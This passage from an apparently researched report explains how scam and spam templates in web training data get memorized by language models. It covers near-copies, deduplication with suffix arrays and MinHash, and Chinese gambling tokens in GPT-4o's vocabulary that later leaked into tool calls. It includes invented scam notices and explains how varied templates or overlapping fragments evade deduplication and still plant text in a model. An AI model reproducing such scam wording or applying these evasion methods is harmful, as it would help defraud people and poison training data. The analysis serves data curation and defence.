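In nearly all of the tests, additional copies increased memorization less in the models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. If that held exactly, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to about 940 copies in the 5.9 trillion tokens used for Olmo 3. This is a long extrapolation, because the experiment covers only a fivefold difference in corpus size. Increasing model size had the opposite effect to increasing corpus size, since the 8-billion-parameter models memorized texts from fewer copies than the smaller ones did.

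A result from Kandpal and colleagues fits the idea of relative frequency. Doubling the number of passes through the whole corpus roughly tripled the number of copied sequences, whereas their figure for ten copies implies that if one text had twice as many copies, the model would generate it about eight times as often. Extra passes expose the model to a text more often without making that text more common relative to the rest.

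When a text appears in training also affects whether a model memorizes it. Wei and colleagues trained six models that received the inserted texts only during part of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model that received them throughout. A model can therefore forget a text that stops appearing, although some forgotten passages return later in training.

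Models probably forget few scam templates this way, because developers usually shuffle their training data, which spreads the copies of one campaign over the whole run. If a developer instead trained on crawls in date order, the model might forget an old campaign but still remember a recent one.

The number of copies a model needs to memorize a text also changes during training. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) studied small versions of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Rarer sequences needed fewer presentations than common ones, and memorization sped up as training went on. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some new sequences from a single presentation. Those models are tiny by current standards, but if large models behave the same way, they may memorize a scam page that appears late in training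 from only a few copies.

### Copy counts for Comma and Olmo 3

In a recent extraction test, Barmina and colleagues drew each model's prompts from 1,000 training documents. For each document, they counted how often the 100-token sequence of the prompt and its true continuation occurs in the corpus. The table shows the share of outputs that continued the document correctly for 50 tokens, with the number of prompts in brackets.

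| Model and corpus | One copy | 2 to 9 copies | 10 or more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 0.9% (938) | 1.1% (36) | 48.5% (26) |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 0.8% (938) | 0.6% (36) | 45.0% (26) |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 0.6% (941) | 4.4% (57) | 100.0% (2) |
| Olmo 3, Dolma 3 | 0.2% (86) | 0.9% (703) | 2.8% (211) |

For Comma, the 26 most repeated sequences account for nearly three fifths of all correct continuations. With so small a sample, a few unusual documents could change the 48.5% figure considerably. The trend is the same in the larger sample for Olmo 3, but the rate for ten or more copies is only 2.8%.

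Relative frequency may explain part of this gap. Comma's corpus has about 464 billion tokens and Olmo 3's about 6 trillion, so ten copies make up a share roughly 13 times as large in Comma's. Comma also trained on 2 trillion tokens, so it went through its corpus about four times on average. Olmo 3 has more than four times as many parameters, which by itself should have made its rate higher. The gap may also exist partly because the last column has no upper limit, so some of Comma's 26 sequences could be licenses with thousands of copies.

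Olmo 3 is more relevant to scam text on the open web because its corpus comes mostly from web crawls. Its 2.8% rate comes from conditions favorable to repetition, with 50 tokens of the original document as the prompt.

Repetition in the corpus doesn't explain every match. With no prompt, 6.6% of Comma's outputs contained a long match whose first 50 tokens occur only once in the corpus. This may be partly because Comma made repeated passes through the data during training, and partly because of near-duplicates, which a count of exact copies misses.

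### Templates with changing details

Scam text is often almost the same from copy to copy. Take an invented delivery notice that a gang posts in 5,000 versions:

> Your parcel from [shop] is waiting at our [city] depot because the address on the label is incomplete. To have it delivered, please pay the redelivery fee of [amount] within 48 hours at [link]. We return unclaimed parcels to the sender.

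The words outside the brackets form a frame of about 45 tokens that is identical in all 5,000 versions, so training on each version makes the frame more probable. The text inside the brackets varies. If 40 shops appear equally often, training pushes the probability of each one toward 1 in 40, because equal probabilities give the lowest average loss. If every version has its own link, no link becomes much more probable.

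A model that later writes the notice may reproduce one version completely, combine a shop from one version with a link from another, or invent a plausible city and a link that occur in no version. The outcome depends on how often each detail recurs. A phone number that appears in 4,000 of the 5,000 versions is likely to be memorized along with the fixed text, while a link that appears once is less likely to be.

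The frame can therefore be common in the output even if every complete version is rare. If each of the 45 frame tokens has a probability of 0.99, a model that has begun the notice reproduces the whole frame about 64% of the time. But with 5,000 equally common links, it would reproduce any particular version less than once in 7,000 attempts.

### How near-copies reinforce each other

Experiments confirm that a model memorizes a text better when its training data also contains inexact copies of it. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) further trained four existing models on data that contained artificial 100-token sequences and altered copies of them, then measured how well each model recognized the original sequences. To calculate what fraction of an exact copy each altered copy was worth, they repeated the training with different numbers of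 exact copies and found the number that gave the same result.

Copies with 10 of their 100 tokens replaced at random contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorization as exact copies. With half the tokens replaced, they still contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much. The models came from EleutherAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta and had 1 billion to 3 billion parameters.

Another of their experiments used text that was more like a scam template. They cut each sequence into 20-token pieces and put random tokens between them, much as a template has changing details between its fixed parts. With one random token in each gap, a copy was worth 0.83 of an exact one, and with ten it was worth 0.70. When the researchers scattered the pieces separately across the training data, the value fell to 0.48. The model had therefore learned the order of the pieces across the gaps as well as the pieces themselves.

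By these figures, 1,000 versions of a template with short blanks might help a model memorize the fixed wording about as much as 700 to 830 exact copies would, assuming the effects simply add up. If a link differs in every version, the other versions don't help the model memorize it.

Near-copies are also very common. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a training corpus from which duplicate documents had been removed. A sequence with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 copies with about 10% of their tokens changed. If each near-copy contributes 0.6 to 0.8 as much to memorization as an exact copy, those 3,000 would add the equivalent of 1,800 to 2,400 exact copies, more than the 1,000 exact copies themselves. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) reports that almost 30% of the repeated sequences examined in the Pile have at least one near-copy that differs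 by no more than four tokens. Studies that group text by its number of exact copies, including those by Carlini and colleagues and by Barmina and colleagues, therefore put some text in too low a group.

In at least some settings, the numbers of exact and near-exact copies in the training data explain much of what models memorize. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) studied models trained further on small datasets. These counts accounted for most of the memorization for a collection of company emails and a collection of chatbot conversations.

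Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases reinforced a model's memory of a sequence mainly through the tokens they shared with it, and hardly at all through their shared meaning. A model would therefore memorize a gang's wording less strongly if the gang rewrote every message from scratch. But Wei and colleagues could still recover personal details from models they had trained on several paraphrases of each biography. A model may similarly memorize contact details, such as a phone number, that stay the same across a hundred differently worded notices.

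### Templates in what OLMo memorized

In *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting*, Leybzon (2024) found templates in the training data of a real model, an early OLMo with 7 billion parameters. He gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 1.2 million training documents, and it produced the next 32 exactly for 2.19% of them. Such short passages make this a weaker test than longer ones would.

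Another language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, sorted the documents by type. It labeled 51.9% of the memorized documents as promotional and 1.6% as contact information, compared with 32.7% and 0.5% of a random sample. Some labels are wrong, but Leybzon found few errors in the promotional category.

The result for promotional text doesn't hold for every corpus. Leybzon repeated the test with Pythia, a model trained on the Pile. The classifier labeled only 6.3% of the random sample and 5.4% of the memorized documents as promotional. More than 60% of what Pythia had memorized was code or license text.

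Leybzon also saved the answers of 112 versions of OLMo from different points in training. Many of the documents that stayed memorized throughout the last 80% of training followed templates, especially templates with contact details. They included business listings with a slot for the address and phone number, pages for people who had not joined a website, and hotel pages about cancellation. One group was advertisements for a free dating site that were identical except for the name of the town. The site may be lawful, but gambling and adult spam swap place names in the same way.

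Some of these completions require less memorization than they seem to. On the pages about missing people, the person's name appears twice in the first few words and again later. A model that has learned the template can copy the name from the prompt and complete the page correctly, even if it has learned nothing about that person. If the prompt doesn't contain the phone number, the model must either have memorized it or make one up. OLMo's curators masked the personal details their software detected, which protects many real numbers but leaves the surrounding template in place.

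### Completing text that was not in the training data

If a model can memorize a passage from near-copies, removing every exact copy from the training data should not always prevent memorization. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They trained a model and collected the 50-token passages that it could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

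The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages exactly. A stricter filter, which also deleted text that shared shorter stretches with a passage, reduced the figure to about 1%. Liu and colleagues found three main reasons for the remaining completions. Some passages had near-copies that the exact filter missed. Others shared shorter stretches with text that remained in the corpus. The rest followed a pattern that a model can work out, such as counting.

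The 40% applies only to passages that the first model had already memorized, so it doesn't measure how often a model completes unseen text in general. Memorized passages tend to have near-copies, and the parcel notice would be a typical case. If the version that names one shop and one city is deleted, a new model can still learn the template from the 4,999 others, and the user's prompt may supply the missing names.

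Liu and colleagues also induced such completions deliberately. They built training sets from overlapping fragments of a text, each too short for the filter to count as a match. After further training on these fragments, models completed the whole text, although it never appeared in one piece in the training data.

### Why exact matching gives the wrong count

A search for long matches would miss most copies of the parcel notice. A complete notice has about 60 tokens, but the longest unbroken stretch of its frame, from "depot" to "fee of", has only about 25. Whether the notice passes the 50-token threshold depends almost entirely on the blanks.

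| How the model fills the blanks | Longest match in the corpus | Counted as a long match? |
|---|---|---|
| All details from one version | About 60 tokens | Yes |
| Each detail from a different version | About 30 tokens | No |
| All details invented | About 25 tokens | No |

In all three cases, the model repeats the same 37 words of the template from its training data. If it filled the blanks from a single version in one case in 20, a count of long matches would understate its use of the template by a factor of 20.

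Allowing for gaps is a better solution than lowering the threshold, which brings in chance matches. Barmina and colleagues calculated a second measure that joins matching blocks of words when only a few other words separate them, and they mention a search tool, SoftMatcha 2, that tolerates substituted words. Either approach could recognize the parcel notice with a new shop and city, though a long link might still break the match.

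A model can also write a convincing scam message without copying one from its training data. Suppose it writes: "We could not deliver your package today. Please confirm your address and pay the small handling charge to arrange a new delivery." This example, also invented, has the same purpose as the parcel notice, but the two share no phrase longer than two words. A model could compose it from what it has learned about delivery companies, genuine payment reminders and news articles that warn about fraud. Scams imitate ordinary business messages, so a model that writes good business messages can also write a plausible scam.

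A word-for-word match with a known scam is weak evidence of memorization if the match is short and made up of stock phrases. Details that are hard to guess are much better evidence. If the output contains a particular phone number, or an odd misspelling next to a particular company name, and the same detail appears in the training data but not in the prompt, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

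The most reliable test is to train the same model with and without the template and compare the outputs. Wei and colleagues did this with book passages and biographies, and the same method would work equally well for a fake delivery notice.

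## What deduplication changes

Removing repeated text before training reduces memorization, as expected if models memorize text mainly because it recurs. In the experiment that established this, models trained on deduplicated data copied about a tenth as much training text when writing without a prompt as models trained on the original data. But deduplication software finds only copies that match closely enough, keeps one of them, and does not distinguish a scam from a license. Short scam templates and spam newly written for each page can therefore remain in the data.

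### Two algorithms and a fake renewal notice

Here is another invented notice, 88 words long:

> Your [company] subscription has renewed for another year and we have charged [amount] to the card on your account. If you did not ask for this renewal, you can cancel it within 24 hours and receive a full refund. After that the payment becomes final and our billing team can no longer reverse it. We are sorry for any trouble this may cause and thank you for being a loyal customer. To cancel the renewal and get your money back, please fill in the short form at [link]

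Suppose a crawl contains three versions of the same scam message, each with a different link. Version 1 names Norvane and $289.99, version 2 names Calderix and $349.99, and version 3 names Ostrella and $399.99. Versions 1 and 2 each fill a separate page, while version 3 is a comment under a 400-word recipe.

The first algorithm uses a suffix array, the same sorted index that researchers use to find long matches. The software compares neighboring entries in the index and marks every stretch of at least 50 tokens that they share. It keeps one copy of each stretch and cuts the others. In the renewal notice, the 74 words between the amount and the link are well over 50 tokens and are identical in all three versions. The software leaves version 1 whole and cuts these words from versions 2 and 3. The first 13 words and the links of those two versions remain, because the changing names and amounts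 break up the repetition there.

The second algorithm, MinHash, compares whole documents. *FOLD* (2026) describes the usual procedure in four steps:

1. The software splits each page into overlapping runs of words, here five words long. Each version of the notice contains 84 such runs.
2. A hash function turns every run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The software keeps the smallest number on the page, then repeats this with many other hash functions.
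3. It divides these smallest numbers into groups. Two pages become a candidate pair if all their numbers agree in at least one group.
4. It compares the candidates more closely and treats sufficiently similar pages as duplicates.

Two pages have the same smallest number with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity, the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in both pages together. Versions 1 and 2 share 76 runs, and each has 8 of its own:

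J = 76 / (76 + 8 + 8) ≈ 0.83

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of 8 and skipped the closer comparison. With their settings, the chance of a match is:

P = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴ ≈ 0.97

The software will therefore almost certainly discard version 1 or version 2. It will not detect version 3 as a duplicate, because the surrounding recipe lowers its similarity to the others to 0.15. The table shows the case where MinHash keeps version 1.

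| Method | Version 1, own page | Version 2, own page | Version 3, under a recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix array | Whole notice | First 13 words and link | Recipe, first 13 words and link |
| MinHash | Whole notice | Nothing | Recipe and whole notice |
| MinHash, then suffix array | Whole notice | Nothing | Recipe, first 13 words and link |

The shorter parcel notice invented earlier can escape both methods. Its longest fixed stretch has about 25 tokens, half the suffix-array method's minimum. Two versions with a different shop, city, amount and link share 37 of their 41 words, but each isolated change alters up to five of the five-word runs, so their similarity is only 0.32. MinHash would match them about once in 600 tries. If they differed only in the link, it would match them about 80% of the time. A gang that varies more details therefore gets more versions into the corpus, even if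 it doesn't intend to influence language models.

### The wedding advertisement in C4

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues tested both methods in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. They used C4, a web corpus whose makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, but one 61-word passage still appeared in it 61,036 times, word for word. The passage advertises wedding designs in clumsy English: "We'd be honored if you can apply some or all of these design".

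MinHash marked 3.04% of C4's pages as near-duplicates, and the largest cluster contained 250,933 pages. Suffix-array matching showed that 7.18% of tokens belonged to repeated stretches. Much of the near-duplicate text was computer-generated and differed only in the names of places, businesses or products. All 984 pages of a site presented as a Swarovski jewelry outlet were near-duplicates, as were all 682 pages of a site named after football jerseys. Lee and colleagues did not check whether these shops were honest, but the pages are built like scam templates.

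The researchers trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the original corpus and one on each deduplicated version. Each model wrote 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt. The table shows the share of output tokens that were part of long matches with the training data.

| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate pages removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
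| Repeated stretches removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication reduced copying by a factor of 6 to 14, depending on the method and the length of training. It did not make the models generally worse at predicting text.

The result probably applies to scam templates, because most of the memorized passages were advertisements. One of them, which occurs 5,497 times in C4, lists a toll-free number to call and promises to arrange a first meeting. The model reproduced the number along with the sales pitch. Nothing suggests that this business was fraudulent, but fake-support notices have the same form.

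Lee and colleagues also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of web pages. When the page had near-duplicates in the training data, 35.9% of the original model's output tokens were in long matches, compared with 3.3% and 5.7% for the deduplicated models. For unique pages, the original model's figure was 0.42%. Removing near-duplicate pages left that figure unchanged, and removing repeated stretches of text cut it to 0.22%.

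### Why the most repeated passages survive

Carlini and colleagues later ran extraction tests on the same three models and found that deduplication helped only for passages with up to about 100 copies in the original C4. The model trained without repeated stretches completed 1.2% of passages with fewer than 35 copies, compared with 3.6% for the original model. Passages that had occurred at least 408 times were significantly easier to extract than less repeated ones, even after deduplication.

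The researchers suspect that software fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes always misses some duplicates, partly because there are several reasonable definitions of a duplicate. The misses matter most for the most repeated text. If the software misses 1% of the copies, a passage with 30 copies will usually be reduced to the one copy the software keeps, while a passage with 60,000 will still have about 600. Scam templates that gangs post thousands of times are closer to the second case.

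This doesn't contradict the tenfold reduction in unprompted copying, which depends much more steeply on the number of copies than extraction does.

Templates also produce near-copies that remain after deduplication and contribute to memorization. The deduplicated corpus SlimPajama still contains over 700,000 sequences with at least 1,000 exact copies each. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences with about 1,000 copies each and simulated the removal of shared 50-token stretches. They estimated that about 2,500 near-copies within about 20 token edits of each sequence would remain. If each near-copy contributes 0.3 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, roughly the low end of their estimates at that distance, the 2,500 near-copies have the same effect as about 750 exact copies.

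Small changes are enough to defeat the 50-token rule. In an earlier experiment, Shilov and colleagues planted ten versions of a 100-token sequence in a model's training data, with four tokens replaced in each version. Their test for recognizing the original scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ten exact copies and 0.59 for a single copy, where 0.5 means guessing. Spreading the four changes evenly made little difference to memorization but typically left no shared stretch of 50 tokens. Shilov and colleagues designed the method for copyright holders who want to detect whether a model has trained on their work, but a scam template with a new name or amount every few lines varies in the same way.

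Results from other model families are mixed. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) compared two sets of Pythia models, one trained on the Pile and one on a deduplicated version of it. The models trained on the deduplicated version memorized only slightly less, possibly because they went through their smaller corpus one and a half times, which put some of the repetition back. Carlini and colleagues found a much larger difference for Meta's OPT models, which also had deduplicated training data. Even the 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized less of the Pile than a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model. But OPT's corpus only partly overlaps with the Pile, so deduplication may not be the reason.

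### Deduplication is not a spam filter

Even perfect deduplication would leave one copy of every scam template, but removing the rest is useful because models rarely memorize text they have seen only once. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes a large web corpus, reports that MinHash is particularly good at finding templated pages, such as filler text that many sites publish to attract search engines. Some of the largest clusters of duplicates in the corpus were common spam.

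Deduplication can miss spam that differs from page to page. The Slovak spam farm that Šuppa and colleagues found had more than 1.4 million machine-written pages in FineWeb2, even though the corpus's developers had run MinHash over all the Slovak pages together. MinHash removes a page only if it shares enough five-word runs with another page.

Deduplication can increase the share of such spam because it removes copies of everything else. Penedo and colleagues ran into this problem when they built FineWeb from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They first deduplicated the snapshots against one another, from the newest to the oldest, which removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. Yet models trained on the result scored little better on benchmarks than models trained on text that had not been deduplicated.

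To find out why, the researchers examined a snapshot from late 2013. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens kept after deduplication and another on 171 billion tokens of the removed text, which they had first deduplicated separately. The model trained on the removed text scored higher. In the samples they read, the kept text had more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and formatting errors.

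The order in which the snapshots were deduplicated probably explains much of this. A page in the 2013 snapshot survived only if no later snapshot contained a similar one. Useful pages often stay online for years, so later snapshots contained copies of them, while many spam pages disappear quickly. If short-lived spam made up 4% of a snapshot and all of it survived, it would make up 40% of the tenth that remained after deduplication.

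This finding covers only one old snapshot by itself, so it doesn't show that deduplication generally keeps spam. The better text wasn't lost, because a copy of it remained in a later snapshot. The remark about advertisements comes from reading samples, not from a count. Penedo and colleagues also measured benchmark scores rather than memorization, so a developer cannot use their results to determine which corpus would make a model repeat fewer scams.

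"The FineWeb Datasets" reports that deduplicating each web snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, compared with 4 trillion when deduplicating across all snapshots, and gave better benchmark scores. Lighter ways of removing duplicates across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address, all lowered the scores. The paper suggests that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of duplicate pages, while removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. If so, removing mass-posted scam templates should improve benchmark scores. But with separate deduplication, a page that stays online throughout can remain in the corpus 96 times, once for each snapshot.

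*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) also found that a random sample of DCLM-Baseline, another web corpus, trained better models than a sample taken after deduplicating the whole corpus. This suggests that documents with many copies tend to be better. But the makers of DCLM-Baseline had already filtered it for quality. Among raw web pages, a document with many copies could just as well be a casino advertisement.

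### Deduplication in newer corpora

Developers have responded by deciding separately which copies to remove and which documents the model should see more than once. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes running MinHash over all pages in a language, keeping one page per cluster of near-duplicates and recording the cluster's size. The dataset's developers later used these sizes to repeat some documents. According to the *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025), the models' developers treat the number of copies as one of several signs of quality.

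The makers of Dolma 3 removed duplicates in three stages before they repeated the best-graded pages. Ettinger and colleagues report these figures for its web pages:

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| After the first filters | 38.7 billion |
| Exact copies removed | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicates removed with MinHash | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages removed with suffix arrays | 9.7 billion |

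The last stage removed few whole documents but 14% of the text.

Scam templates could get through this process because of how the corpus was divided. To make the work manageable, the developers split it into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each part separately. If a template's near-copies are spread over all the parts, one can survive in each. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a similar split, in which a rebuilt version of the RefinedWeb corpus was deduplicated in 16 parts. Deduplicating the whole corpus at once would have removed another 45% of the documents.

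The other feature is the 500-byte minimum for repeated passages. Even the renewal notice has only about 380 bytes of fixed text between the amount and the link, so the copy under the recipe would survive whole. For longer scam pages, the Dolma 3 method is stricter than the older one. If a stretch of text begins and ends with repeated passages, and such passages make up at least 80% of it, the software deletes the whole stretch, including any names or amounts that change from copy to copy. Ettinger and colleagues describe keeping at least one copy of a repeated passage in their main text, but their appendix describes removing every copy in some cases.

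In the more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers remove exact copies, use MinHash to find likely near-duplicates, and then count the insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate each pair. They apply this to the entire training mixture and keep whichever document in a pair ranks higher for source and quality. The final comparison would identify the parcel notice as a near-duplicate, since only 4 of its 41 words change, but that comparison happens only if MinHash selects the pair first. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that paraphrased templates and near-duplicates remain in heavily deduplicated corpora.

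After deduplication, developers may deliberately put repetition back. Dolma 3's collection of program code had 137 billion tokens, but the final training mixture had 409 billion, so Olmo 3 was trained on this code about three times on average. That may be one reason why most of the text it copies without a prompt is code. Among web pages, a scam template could at worst keep one copy in each of the 32 parts, with every copy rated high enough in quality to be repeated the maximum seven times. The training data would then contain 224 copies, less than 5% of the 5,000 versions a gang might have posted.

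## Chinese gambling advertisements in the output of GPT models

Spam can also affect a model through its vocabulary, the list of tokens that a developer fixes before training. The vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in May 2024 contains hundreds of stock phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography advertisements, each as a single token. In 2026, users reported that GPT models were writing such phrases in the middle of programming and customer-service tasks. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in July but has not published a cause.

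### How a spammed phrase becomes a token

Developers often build a model's vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, a method that comes from data compression. A program splits a large sample of text into words, for example at the spaces, and splits the words into bytes. It then counts how often each pair of neighboring units occurs and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats these two steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want, about 200,000 tokens for GPT-4o.

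Chinese has no spaces between words, so the merging can continue across a whole phrase. Suppose the sample contains the slogan 天天中彩票 ("win the lottery every day") 5,000 times, along with ordinary text. The counts below are invented, and the merging starts from whole characters to keep the example short. Real tokenizers start from bytes, and each Chinese character takes three.

| Merge | New token | Occurrences |
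|---|---|---|
| 天 + 天 | 天天 ("every day") | 8,000 |
| 彩 + 票 | 彩票 ("lottery") | 7,000 |
| 中 + 彩票 | 中彩票 ("win the lottery") | 5,500 |
| 天天 + 中彩票 | 天天中彩票 (the slogan) | 5,000 |
| 您 + 好 | 您好 ("hello") | 2,000 |

The gambling slogan becomes a token before the polite word for "hello" does because the program chooses tokens only by frequency. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 points out in *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告?* (2026), an article on ChatGPT's gambling ads, that ordinary writing seldom repeats long phrases word for word, while advertisers paste the same ones across many sites. The longest Chinese tokens are therefore the most likely to be spam.

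### The polluted tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary

*Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* (Pinheiro, 2026) reports that Tianle Cai, then a doctoral student at Princeton, noticed the spam shortly after GPT-4o's release. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic count in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. A team of 12 native speakers labeled the Chinese tokens, looking up unclear ones on Google. They called a token polluted if its content was undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese.

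Of the roughly 1,660 tokens with more than two Chinese characters, 773 (46.6%) were polluted. Gambling accounted for 459 of these, adult content for 219, online video for 47, unlicensed games for 14 and odd phrases for the other 34. The video category includes phrases as mild as "watch online". The share is much lower among shorter tokens. The researchers trained an automatic detector on 3,920 Chinese tokens, including two-character ones, of which 912 (23%) were polluted.

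The share of spam in the training data can be far smaller than these percentages, which are shares of the vocabulary. A phrase takes up one entry whether it occurs ten thousand times in the sample or ten million.

GPT-4's older vocabulary contained no polluted tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training text may have been cleaner. Another possible reason is that few long phrases of any kind could have become tokens, because the older vocabulary, according to 爱范儿, broke Chinese into small pieces that the new one often keeps together. In other developers' vocabularies, the detector found 118 polluted tokens for BLOOM, 48 for Qwen and 17 for DeepSeek. These counts are too high, because the detector flagged phrases such as "play game" and the name of iQiyi, a large video site.

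GPT models handle their own polluted tokens badly. Zhang and colleagues asked several models to explain each token and repeat it exactly. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the explanations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Explain: normal | Explain: polluted | Repeat: normal | Repeat: polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (old vocabulary) | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
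| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

A model can struggle to repeat a phrase because it receives only a number for each token, not the characters inside it, and has to learn from training what the number stands for. GPT-4 Turbo receives the slogan as several common tokens, which it can copy one by one, while GPT-4o receives it as a single token that may rarely have appeared in its training data.

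### Estimating the spam from token numbers

Each new token gets the next free number, so low numbers generally belong to frequent tokens. Zhang and colleagues used this to estimate how often a phrase occurred in text they could not see. They built vocabularies from public corpora, counted every token and fitted a curve:

F(i) = e^a × i^b

Here F(i) is the frequency of the token with number i, and a and b are fitted constants. By Zipf's law, a rule of thumb about word frequencies, b should be near −1, so token 100,000 would be about twice as frequent as token 200,000. Real tokens scatter widely around the curve, so the researchers also fitted upper and lower limits and tested whether limits from one corpus held for another. In most pairings, between 96% and 99.8% of the polluted tokens fell inside the limits, but only 60% to 69% did when the researchers applied limits from other corpora to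 Dolma.

They then tried the method on mC4, a public web corpus in many languages. To estimate how much of its Chinese text was polluted, they multiplied each Chinese token's estimated frequency by its length, then divided the sum for polluted tokens by the sum for all Chinese tokens. The estimate was 3.13%, about 46% higher than the 2.14% found by a direct count. Both figures cover all polluted tokens, not only those related to gambling.

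A Chinese news page from 2019 in mC4 shows how such text gets into a corpus. It has normal content in the middle and spam at the top and bottom, where the name of a single lottery game appears 67 times. A filter that grades whole pages might well keep it.

Zhang and colleagues estimated that pages related to a Japanese adult-film actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. They based this on her Chinese name, which is token 185,946 in the model's vocabulary. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the estimate, but when they added such pages to the Pile in that proportion and built a new vocabulary, her name became token 181,497, close to the real number.

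They also report that her name appears 2.6 times as often as 您好 ("hello"), but this figure looks misleading. The greeting's token number, 188,633, is only 1.4% higher than that of her name, so the curve gives the two nearly equal frequencies. Most of the 2.6-fold difference probably comes from weighting by length, since her name has five characters and the greeting has two. Still, an actress's name being about as common as "hello" would be a sign of heavily polluted text.

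All these estimates concern the text from which OpenAI built the vocabulary. The models may have trained on different text.

### What gpt-oss reveals about training

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, which use the same vocabulary as GPT-4o and GPT-5. The weights include an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that the model looks up when it reads the token. Embeddings start out small and random, and training changes them. Many training procedures also shrink weights slightly at every step, so the embedding of a token that never occurs in training should end up close to zero.

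About 936 tokens in gpt-oss have very short embeddings, with lengths around 2. They are mainly reserved tokens and bytes that do not occur in valid text. The gambling tokens have much longer embeddings, among the longest for tokens outside the basic Latin alphabet. The embedding of "Daily good lottery" has a length of 206.6 and that of an invitation-code phrase for a lottery site 195.8, compared with 243.7 for the English word "code".

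The length of a token's embedding depends on how much the token was used in training, but also on its starting values and on whether the training procedure shrinks embeddings. OpenAI has not published those details, so long embeddings for gambling tokens don't prove that the models trained on a great deal of gambling spam. The models' answers are better evidence. GPT-5 and gpt-oss each had to translate 49 Chinese tokens with long embeddings, most of them spam, and name the language of each, four times. GPT-5 was right all four times for 18 tokens and wrong all four times for 19. Anthropic's Claude 4, which has a different vocabulary, always answered correctly.

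GPT-5 could hardly have guessed the meaning of a bare number, so those 18 tokens probably appeared in its training data. Many of the other tokens may have been absent or very rare. The models also did better on phrases that appear more often on GitHub, a code-sharing site (rank correlation 0.448). Some GitHub projects are spam, and others are lists of banned words for content moderation, so a model could have learned a casino's name from a list meant to block it. However, phrases that are common on GitHub may simply be common everywhere.

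### Lottery sites in place of tool calls

The 2026 reports mostly involve tool calls, which are messages that make other software do something, such as edit a file. The model writes the tool's name, the word "json" for the data format, and then the data. Control tokens, which users don't normally see, mark where each part begins and ends.

The earliest dated case, from January 23, 2026, appears in *Gpt-5.2 is not following the specified response format, and includes weird tokens*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. A developer of a telephone assistant describes GPT-5.2 writing a correct command to save a caller's number and then adding 乐盈, roughly "happy profit". Other additions included the name of a gambling site, the question "is the software legal", and scraps of Thai, Georgian and Armenian. The developer had switched off the model's reasoning and set the temperature to 0 (greedy decoding),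 so the spam was the text the model rated most likely at each step. A second GPT-5.2, meant to grade the first one's work, responded to the stray text by endlessly repeating an invisible character.

Four days later, by Pinheiro's dating, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 started the main discussion with a report in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?* While trying to edit a file, Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, repeatedly wrote the editing tool's name, each time followed by a phrase such as "win the lottery every day", "QQ lottery" or, in Thai, "free money". Some of the phrases ended up in the user's files.

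Another user in Ryan_Rosztoczy1's discussion posted a log from February 20. In it, GPT-5.3-Codex ended a message in Japanese with a question about a test plan, then added a row of symbols, the name of a tool, an Armenian word, a lottery slogan and a harmless command to look up the date. The command appeared in the answer instead of going to the tool. The user saw Chinese only in long conversations, though the last request filled about 15% of the space available to the model. The older Codex 5.2 did the same task without producing any Chinese.

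GPT-5.2-Chat produced the longest published example. When a developer asked it to call a tool, it instead wrote 15 names and phrases, most of them for gambling, with the tool's name in between. It then repeated the tool's name until the developer restarted the server. The developer posted the same case in the main discussion and in *Is ChatGPT hacked?*. Web search was off, and the instructions in the log contained no Chinese. The fault did not return after the developer removed two settings, one that limited tool calls to zero and one that stopped the model from making several at once.

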